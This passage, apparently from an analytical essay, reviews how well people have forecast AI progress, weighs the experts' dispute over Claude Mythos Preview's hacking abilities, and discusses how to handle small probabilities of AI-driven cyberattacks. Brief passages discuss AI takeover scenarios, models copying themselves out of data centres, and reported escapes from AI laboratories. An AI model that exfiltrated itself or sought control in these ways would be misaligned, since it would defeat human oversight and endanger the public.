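The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is more varied. Respondents to its *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. "Expert" is a broad category here, since 120 of the 277 were computer scientists or worked in industry and the rest were economists or research staff at think tanks.

In October 2026 Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened. Experts, superforecasters and the public had all underestimated progress, experts the least. Most panellists had expected METR's time horizon for software tasks, at 80% success, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to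 have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it had passed $100 billion by July.

Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's and often still too low. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had almost reached 97% by September 2026. He forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

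Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast of 50% on a benchmark by December is already too low if AI scores 60% in July, but if AI has reached only 30% by July, it is too early to call the forecast too high. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he could not score it in October. This bias can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it is a reason to doubt that nearly every forecast was too low.

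Company leaders were the main exception. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well. By contrast, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports that of the five loud public predictions it had settled by September 2026, one came true (Olympiad gold) and four missed, including the prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The verdicts differ partly because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. A threefold error in time matters to someone who has to decide this month whether to hire more security staff. The Ledger also selects loud predictions, which probably makes leaders look worse than they are.

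### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest forecasting error came from researchers who build AI. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. It asked them when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

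Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Nobody had formally validated that result when Todd wrote in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a second Millennium Prize problem, about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The median answer was therefore about 28 years too late.

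How badly the researchers did depends on what a median of 2054 implied about 2026. Someone who gave a solution the same chance every year, and a 50% chance by 2054, would have given it about a 4.5% chance within two years. That is roughly half the average probability the superforecasters of 2022 gave to the four AI results. At those odds, a solution in 2026 is a big surprise, but only about as unlikely as rolling a particular number on a 20-sided die. Todd had estimated a 7% chance by December 2027.

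The survey is large, but its sample has problems. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, states that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of the people replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Researchers at leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. These researchers may have known more about what was coming, or they may just have been more enthusiastic.

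The wording also changed the answers by decades. The median respondent thought there was an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2098 when the question was when it would be possible to automate every occupation. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for a 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions. Many respondents had evidently not thought through what they expected, so it would be a mistake to read much into the exact year 2054.

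Researchers' forecasts of when machines will beat people at every task have moved earlier with each survey, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasters who use all the evidence they have should be about as likely to move their date later as earlier, because if they expected to move it earlier, they should already have done so. Three moves in the same direction suggest that the researchers kept reacting too slowly to progress, although each survey reached different people.

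These results, from Steinhardt's contest to the Millennium Prize problems, mostly reflect one development, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, and some even use the same benchmarks. Counting them as independent results would therefore overstate the evidence against slow forecasts. They clearly show that people underestimated AI's abilities in this period, but they are much weaker evidence that people will do so in the next one, especially since many forecasters have now raised their estimates. Todd says he had corrected his own mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

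### AI 2027 and its slower rival

AI 2027 is the best-known attempt to forecast fast progress in detail. In its April 2025 security supplement, Dean forecast a Cybench score of 80% by December. The actual score recorded in AI Digest's survey was 82%, while the median respondent had forecast 62%. Dean had the advantages of forecasting when some of 2025 was already over and of fitting an S-shaped curve to earlier scores, which many respondents failed to do.

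AI Digest counted published results, while Dean's forecast was for a company's best internal model, with ten tries and a cost limit. Companies' internal models are usually ahead of their public ones, and extra tries raise scores, so AI would probably have scored above 82% under Dean's rules unless the cost limit lowered the score. Even the more aggressive forecast may therefore have been a little low.

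Dean's forecasts of the hacking time horizon are harder to check, since nobody has measured AI against teams of five top professionals on the kind of task Dean meant. They also aren't separate evidence of foresight, because Dean derived them from the Cybench forecast. But one can calculate how fast the horizon would have to double to reach each figure.

| Date | Forecast hacking horizon | Doubling time since the previous date |
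|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 1 month |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | About two weeks |

Up to the end of 2026, Dean's doubling times are close to the 4.7 months that the UK AI Security Institute measured. After that, they depend on a separate assumption that AI will speed up AI research, eventually by a factor of 1,000. The good results so far support the first part of the forecast but are hardly any evidence for the second part, which contains nearly all of the scenario's danger.

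The wider scenario is harder to score because it is a story. It describes the course of events its authors considered most likely, though their median dates were later. Todd cites an estimate that the world has moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. In the scenario, a leading company starts using AI that outperforms its best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90% of the speed, that would happen between about June 2027 and January 2028, assuming the later steps are delayed in the same proportion as the earlier ones. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

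FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on AI 2027's timelines, used the same models to make a slower forecast. It expected AI to take until 2032 to outperform the best programmers because of research bottlenecks, the distractions of running a business and government intervention. A year later, one of its forecasters admitted in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that the scenario had seemed far-fetched at first and that many of its details now looked close to reality. For example, AI 2027 had said that training an AI to write code would also make it a good hacker, and Anthropic described this happening with Claude Mythos Preview.

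Some of the other matches are loose. In AI 2027, people sympathetic to AI safety lose influence inside the leading AI company in 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the US government's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a judge then blocked. Both involve politics and AI safety, but it is easy to find a resemblance between a long story and a year of news. Anyone who had defined a match beforehand would probably have rejected this one.

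After all this, FutureSearch moved its date only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031. That could be stubbornness, but it is also defensible, because the obstacles it had named were real and conflict between government and AI companies had become front-page news. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved their own dates later during 2025, to late 2029 and early 2032 respectively, and then about a year and a half earlier in April 2026. Revising in both directions looks more like responding to evidence than the steady drift in the researcher surveys does. The forecast has not resolved, so it is too early to say which side was right.

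### Ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and came third in AI Digest's survey, tried a method that suits abilities without a good benchmark. In January 2026, Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, an easier one that Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that Cotra gave a 20% chance. Cotra scored the tasks as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

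- **Games:** AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would. It was well short of a good player's results in Slay the Spire 2, a strategic card game.
- **Organising:** Whether AI could arrange a child's birthday party was unclear, and a wedding for 100 guests was far out of reach.
- **Video:** A coherent four-minute film seemed close, and a festival-quality short film might follow by the end of the year.
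- **Game design:** AI could probably make a simple two-hour story game but not an excellent ten-hour one.
- **Mathematics:** AI had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad. It had also proved results good enough for a top journal, though perhaps it could not write the paper well enough.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than forecast, with mathematics well ahead, and organising and video roughly on track. Counting the completed tasks gives less support for this conclusion. Five tasks forecast at 80% and five at 20% should produce about five successes in the year, or about three by mid-August if they come at a steady rate. By then, AI had clearly completed two tasks, or four if judged generously. If it adds only the four-minute film by December, the generous total will be four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, which is exactly what the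 probabilities implied.

Cotra's separate forecast of the time horizon on software tasks was the clearer miss. It already looked too low in early March, although some well-informed people had called Cotra's predictions somewhat too bullish when they were made. Cotra also points out that tasks which are easy to define tend to be easier for AI. A hacking operation against people who fight back is more like organising a wedding, with its unreliable suppliers and changing wishes, than like solving an Olympiad problem.

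### Whether skill carries over

The forecasts that matter most concern events that have not happened, so a good record helps only if the skill behind it carries over to them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, for AI as well as for the other risks. A reader therefore can't use short-run accuracy in that tournament to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust.

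This could mean that the two skills are unrelated, or that the tournament measured short-run skill too crudely to detect a link, because only 38 questions had resolved and many of them were easy. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but it will still concern what AI can do, while the disagreement about catastrophe is mostly about what would happen as a result.

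AI Digest's survey gives a similar result over a shorter period. People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 made higher forecasts on some benchmarks than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the benchmark questions. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be luck. Accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025 are therefore compatible with very different views about the next decade. Someone may expect scores to rise quickly and still think high scores mean little outside the test.

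Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that skill at forecasting AI's abilities does not extend to politics, international relations or culture. The main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. It also predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, but there was less propaganda than Kokotajlo feared, and the internet did not split that way. AI 2027 also predicted that China would start merging its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

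Nardo attributes the good forecasts of abilities mostly to people taking smooth trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. No such trend exists for how voters will react to a disaster or whether the US and China will negotiate. This explanation is plausible and agrees with AI Digest's survey, in which people forecast RE-Bench almost perfectly and public concern badly. But the evidence comes mainly from two scenarios with the same lead author, and sorting their claims involves judgement. For example, Nardo counts a correct prediction about AI companies' revenue among the mostly technical successes, though the AI Digest respondents found revenue harder to forecast than any benchmark.

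Someone who forecast Cybench well has shown some skill at predicting whether an AI model will be able to break into well-defended machines, and perhaps how soon anyone will be able to download such a model. The harm from AI hacking also depends on people's choices, such as whether criminals will change methods that already make them money and how quickly hospitals will repair their systems. Almost none of the resolved questions in these records tested forecasts of such choices, so even the best record on benchmarks should leave a reader nearly as unsure as before about the chance of a billion-dollar attack.

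## Weighing experts who disagree

When track records don't show which expert to believe, a reader can still compare the experts' arguments. Experts on AI hacking often seem to disagree more than they do. They may mean different things by "hacking", have seen different tests, expect different behaviour from criminals, or sell competing products. Each of these calls for a different response, so it is worth finding out which applies before taking a side or a middle position.

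### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a billion-dollar AI-driven attack by 2028 at 20% and another puts it at 1%.

1. Put the same written question to both, with a date, a threshold and a judge. If their numbers now come out close together, they were using words differently and have little left to argue about.

2. Compare what they have seen. Find out which model version, which tests and which month each of them is relying on, then show each the other's evidence. Someone who doesn't change their number should be able to say why the new evidence doesn't matter.

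3. Ask for a probability at each step from ability to harm. Perhaps both experts give the necessary AI a 50% chance of existing in time, but one thinks a billion-dollar attack would then be 40% likely and the other thinks 2%. That alone produces 20% and 1%. A new benchmark record would hardly narrow the gap, because they already agree about ability, but evidence about how criminals choose their methods might.

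4. Look at interests last. Nearly everyone who knows this subject earns a living from it, so a reader who starts with motives can dismiss anybody. An interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false.

Readers can rarely question the experts themselves, but they can often work out the answers from what the experts have published.

### The dispute over Mythos

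In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Besides repeating the Firefox experiment, they ran the model on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the crashes it caused on a five-level scale, with the fifth level being complete control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully updated programs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning. But more than 99% of the flaws it had found hadn't been fixed yet, so Anthropic couldn't describe them, and outsiders had to take most of these claims on trust.

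Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its release. Others cited the experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, describes a scan of curl run by someone with access to the model. The scan produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, judged another to be an ordinary bug and rejected the other three. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in under a year, and he concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He added that curl was only one program and that the model might be much better on others.

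A third objection came from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company showed eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, and all eight recognised the flaw. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay that weighs the sceptics' arguments, points out that the models had detailed hints about where to look and what to look for. Without hints, much of the work is finding the right few lines in a very large program.

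After a reader's challenge, AISLE also gave six of the models the repaired code, three times each. Three reported a flaw every time, and only one never did. A defender learns nothing from a model that answers "vulnerable" whether or not the flaw is there, so the eight correct answers are much weaker evidence than they seem.

In June, Epoch AI showed that many of these people were talking about different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early internal version that really was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Many of the first comparisons also relied on nearly saturated tests.

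Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into an index that mostly measures exploit writing. By this index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The interval for Mythos Preview is wide, ranging from a lead no larger than the central estimate for GPT-5.5 to more than a year of extra progress from a single release. We can therefore be confident that the model was ahead of the trend, but much less confident about how far. The index also depends on judgement. For example, the makers of one benchmark thought only 60 to 70% of its tasks were possible, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score, though it found that any ceiling from 50% up gave similar results.

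Epoch AI left open whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws on the same budget. The number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for the search, and an older model with the same credits might have found many of the same flaws. To settle the question, someone would have to run both models on the same code with equal budgets and count the flaws that maintainers confirm.

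The May scan of curl can't settle the disagreement. Mythos Preview found a single flaw, which Epoch AI took as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything it could. But by November, Stenberg's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl for 2026, compared with 188 published in the project's whole history up to May. Some of the 81 must predate the scan, but Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that an Anthropic scan found five more in November. Unless all the later finds were in new code, the May scan missed some, either because the model couldn't detect them or because whoever ran it stopped too early.

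Most of the dispute was therefore about words and evidence. Cheng and colleagues wrote that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. The scan of curl didn't test this, so it could have been unremarkable, as Stenberg said, even if the model was dangerous, as Anthropic said.

### The case for limited harm

Many security specialists accept that AI has become good at hacking and still expect it to do limited harm. One reason is that attackers seldom need the new ability, because they can often log in with a stolen password. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article by a former intern at the Washington think tank CSIS, 82% of the intrusions that defenders detected in 2025 involved no malicious software. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that identity weaknesses, which include stolen passwords,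 played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations.

AI helps these attackers mainly by making familiar methods faster and cheaper. Attacks by groups that use AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, yet most relied on existing techniques. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on a phishing email if AI had written it. CSIS expects mid-level groups to gain most, because they know enough to correct the AI's mistakes but used to lack the staff to work this fast. The person who used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies still directed every stage. Defenders who concentrate on AI-written zero-days may therefore neglect the attacks that are already happening.

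Other specialists object to the most extreme predictions. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), published by the news site CyberScoop, collects several of their views. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complains about people who go from "AI can hack everything" to "AI can control everything" to "AI will kill us all" without defending any of the steps. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres.

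Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, last or escape the police.

The third argument is that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Joshua Saxe, on ChinaTalk, thinks it has done so far, through mass bug repair and better network monitoring. Defenders have some natural advantages. A company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it, while an attacker's exploit may stop working at any time. Epoch AI cites a report by Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's partners, that the newest models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three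 weeks. This suggests that defenders can now find flaws much faster, but not that they gain more than attackers.

There is also a precedent in fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs to make it crash. When programmers first used them, some people feared that attackers would benefit. Attackers did benefit, but according to Carlini and colleagues, fuzzers are now an essential part of defence. Saxe adds that basic, well-known precautions would have stopped the escapes from AI laboratories in 2026.

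This is a good case, and parts of it are hard to answer. But attackers may rely on stolen passwords partly because zero-days have been scarce and expensive. If AI makes zero-days cheap, the methods attackers used in 2025 will be a poor guide to what they do next. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, thinks the near future may look more like 2003. That year, a worm called SQL Slammer spread through one common flaw, and the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week. CSIS's reassurance also depended partly on Anthropic keeping Mythos Preview restricted. By October, a model that anyone could download had come close to Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index.

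Tait's argument is convincing about a model that copies itself, but it doesn't cover criminals who download a model and rent the machines to run it. "Zero chance" is also a bold forecast when the cost of running a given level of AI keeps falling. Martin is right that Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet lacks a mechanism, and the warning would also be hard to score. That is a reason to give a takeover a low probability, but a far smaller event would still be a disaster, as WannaCry was.

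The defenders' advantage depends on repairs reaching the machines that need them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the debate overlooks most companies, which run old software and have too few security staff. In *The End-State Fallacy*, Lahav argues that AI is currently improving attack faster than defence, and that people shouldn't expect the next few years to resemble the eventual balance. He runs Irregular, a security company that would benefit from more spending on defence. But even well-run projects are struggling. AI-written reports overloaded curl's maintainers so badly that in October they started handling all but the most serious ones in public, accepting that this gives attackers slightly longer to use the flaws.

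The two sides partly describe different periods and different victims. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win eventually, after a transition that "may be tumultuous", and Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term openings for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. For a forecast that ends in 2028, the transition matters most, so the long-run argument should lower the probability only slightly. The figures on how attackers get in deserve more weight because they come from real break-ins, but they may not stay true for long. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence partners that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years".

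### Which expertise, and whose interest

People who test models for a living are the best judges of whether an ability exists. Stenberg can judge about as well as anyone whether a reported flaw in curl is real, but that gives him no special insight into what criminals will do next. Analysts such as Guerrero-Saade know which methods attackers use, but only from attacks that somebody notices. People who repair hospital networks after break-ins know what a break-in costs and how long updates take, and machine-learning researchers have no special expertise in either.

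Turning expert knowledge into a probability is a separate skill. Superforecasters have practised it most, although in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. It makes sense to get the facts about each step from people who know that step, and have someone with a good forecasting record combine the numbers.

A reader can discount for an expert's commercial interest by asking how likely the expert would be to make the same claim if it were false. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a new model is a major advance in hacking. Its maker would announce a major advance perhaps 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to 27%. If the model instead passed an outside laboratory's hard test, which a major advance would pass 90% of the time and an ordinary model 5%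 of the time, the estimate should rise from 20% to 82%.

People with a stake in the outcome probably publish selectively more often than they invent results. Anthropic chose which flaws to showcase, and AISLE chose a test that removed the hardest part of the job. Results that hurt the publisher's case therefore deserve extra weight. For example, AISLE found that most of the models it tested raised false alarms about repaired code.

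It also helps to know who checked a claim. Reviewers hired by Anthropic checked 198 of its vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. In November, curl's maintainers confirmed only 5 of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported to them. The two figures measure different things, and 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, usually an ordinary bug. The maintainers have a motive too, to confirm fewer reports, because each confirmed vulnerability means more work for a tired team, and they had recently raised their standard for what counts. The share of such reports that matter is probably somewhere between the two figures, and nearer to curl's for software that people have already checked heavily.

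### Five forecasts and three averages

Experts usually still disagree after they clear up misunderstandings, and people tend to average their forecasts. Suppose five experts give the same event chances of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The median, or middle forecast, is 2%, while the mean is 10.7%.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability. Here the odds are about 0.0050, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 0.667. The fifth root of their product is 0.0378, which corresponds to a probability of 3.6%.

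The table shows how each average responds if one person becomes more extreme.

| Forecasts | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 2% | 3.6% | 10.7% |
| The 40% becomes 95% | 2% | 6.9% | 21.7% |
| The 0.5% becomes 0.005% | 2% | 1.5% | 10.6% |

The median doesn't depend on how far the most extreme forecasts are from the rest. This is useful in a large group where some people answer carelessly or misread the question, and the forecasting site Metaculus uses the median to combine answers to yes-or-no questions. This is a drawback if someone with an extreme forecast knows something the others don't.

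The mean is right if the five forecasts represent rival theories, each equally likely to be correct. If one of them puts the risk at 40%, the overall risk is at least 8%, however small the other four numbers are. But the mean barely changes when a low forecast drops from one in 200 to one in 20,000, and a single very high forecast can dominate it.

The geometric mean of odds gives a tenfold disagreement about odds the same weight whether it is between 0.1% and 1% or between 1% and 10%. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, it also doubles the odds of the average, which isn't true of the mean of their probabilities. These properties make it a good choice for a few careful forecasters who have thought about small probabilities. It fails if one of them says 0%, because the average is then 0% whatever the others believe.

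None of these methods accounts for experts having independent reasons for their forecasts. Suppose two people start at 10%, each learns a different reassuring fact, and each drops to 2%. If the facts are independent, someone who knew both would say about 0.4%, but any average of the two forecasts is still 2%. For forecasts about AI hacking, the correction for independence should usually be small, since most experts have read about the same few models and incidents.

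Adding more forecasters can also make an average worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08, which means it gave roughly 11% less probability to what happened. In the spring round, Metaculus had chosen its top ten by their results on separate questions, so their advantage didn't come only from picking the winners afterwards. A smaller panel with a proven record may therefore be more useful than a survey of everyone in the field.

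An average can also hide the most useful information. In the example, none of the experts believes 3.6%. Three think the event very unlikely, one takes it seriously and one thinks it almost as likely as not. The 40% answer accounts for three-quarters of the mean, which would drop to 3.4% without it. An organisation with an action threshold of 5% would act on the mean but not on the median or the geometric mean, so whoever picked the formula would in effect decide whether it acted. It is better to publish all five numbers, then ask the person at 40% which step from ability to harm they think is so much more likely than the other experts do.

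### Ranges that can't all be right

Experts' ranges can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. In late 2024, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, giving ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a major programming competition.

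Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that at most half of the readers could be right on one question, whatever the answer turned out to be, although all of them claimed to be 90% sure of their ranges. For example, if half of a group answers 20 to 40% and the other half answers 70 to 90%, no result can fall inside both ranges, so at least half must be wrong. Anyone unsure could have answered 0 to 100%. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's jobs and among people who thought it would never be useful.

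Readers can check any panel by counting, for each possible answer, how many of the 90% ranges include it. If no answer is inside more than 60% of the ranges, at least 40% of them will miss the true answer. In that case, the members disagree more than they admit, and a reader should use a wider range than most of them give. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months is probably a more honest answer than a confident claim that Mythos changed everything or nothing, though it may look unhelpfully wide. The check doesn't show which members are overconfident, and a group whose ranges all overlap can still be wrong together.

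### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems now forecast short-term questions about as well as very good human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) admits he changed his mind about AI forecasters within a year, though he now works with one of the companies that make them.

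Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared the latest AI with human forecasts from 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for the autumn. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that no forecaster, human or AI, reliably beat the market price it was shown on the benchmark's prediction-market questions, so matching the superforecasters on those questions may partly mean copying the same price equally well. The summer results on Metaculus are better evidence of a near tie because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

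Few of these questions resemble a rare disaster several years away. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%, and nobody has a record of similar events that could show which estimate is better. On whether AI hacking will cause a billion-dollar loss by 2028, an AI forecast deserves about as much weight as one from a well-read generalist with a good short-term record. Several AI forecasts that agree shouldn't count for much more than one, because they often come from the same models. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of its spring bots, the ten most successful who replied were all using recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

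## Mistakes with small probabilities

A reader who has compared the experts may settle on a probability of about 3% for a serious AI-driven attack. People often mishandle numbers this small, in ways that make the danger look either smaller or larger than it is. Someone who guards against only one kind of error will end up making the other.

### Rounding down

On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that there would be at least 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later, and there were. Scott Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) argues that the pandemic was very hard to predict, and that the worse failure was that journalists and the experts they relied on treated "this probably won't be a disaster" as "this won't be a disaster". If they thought the chance was 10%, he writes, the headline should have been a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills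 hundreds of thousands of people.

Alexander once surveyed a forum about cryonics, the practice of freezing people's brains after death in case someone can revive them later. Frequent users, many of whom had already paid for it, put the chance of success at 12%, while a control group with no interest in cryonics put it at 15%. The control group gave slightly better odds but treated them as no chance, whereas the frequent users thought a small chance was worth paying for. The survey was informal, and Alexander admits that both numbers may be much too high, but it suggests that rounding a small probability down to zero is a separate mistake from estimating it badly.

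His case against the journalists is less certain, because he can't know what probability they had in mind, if any. The superforecasters also gave their 3% in answer to a question about a single date, so someone could have agreed with it and still thought a pandemic by the summer quite likely.

Rounding a small probability down to zero is tempting because it nearly always works. In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a security guard who assumes that every noise is the wind and is right 99.9% of the time. Alexander points out that a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would do the job equally well. If the guard hears two noises a week, or about a thousand in ten years, he will miss roughly one robbery in that time, and robberies are the only thing his employer pays him to notice.

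Experts who use such a rule also make other people too confident. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts agree, even though the experts all relied on the same rule and had no further evidence. Readers can check for this by asking whether the expert would have said the same thing if the danger were real. If so, the reassurance is not evidence of safety.

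In *lessons from covid predictions always use multiple models*, a forecaster recalls expecting in January 2020 that the new virus would level off before it spread worldwide, because swine flu, SARS, Ebola and Zika had all fizzled out. That was a reasonable starting point, but by Laplace's rule, four scares that came to nothing still leave a 17% chance that the fifth will be serious, which is too high to ignore.

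Rounding a small probability can also lose information even when it isn't rounded to zero. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) and its 2015 draft both replaced every forecast between 0 and 14% with the middle of that range, about 7%, and compared the Brier scores. The draft used 764,448 forecasts and reported large losses of accuracy. The published version used 888,328 forecasts and found smaller losses.

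| Group | Average loss, 2015 draft | Average loss, 2018 | Loss on the median question, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 146% | 86% | 32% |
| All participants | 32% | 3% | None (0.5% better) |

The 86% sounds more dramatic than it is. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 7% has one of about 0.005, which is fifty times worse but still tiny. It matters more that superforecasters could evidently tell 1% from 7%, while the participants as a whole gained little or nothing from such fine distinctions. So it makes sense to take the difference between 1% and 5% seriously from a forecaster with a good record, and less seriously from others. However, the average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed, and nobody has shown that superforecasters can make such fine distinctions several years ahead.

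### Risks that return every quarter

A 3% chance of an attack each quarter amounts to about a 22% chance of at least one attack over two years (1 − 0.97⁸). A manager who dismisses the 3% as too small every quarter accepts the 22% risk without ever considering it. Alexander's essay also describes a volcano with a one in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one eruption over the story's five hundred years.

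This arithmetic assumes that the risk stays the same each quarter, even after many quarters without an attack. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that some criminal group has an AI-written worm and, if one does, a 30% chance each quarter that the group releases it. The risk in the first quarter is again 3%, but over two years it is only 9.4%, because each quarter without an attack makes it less likely that the worm exists.

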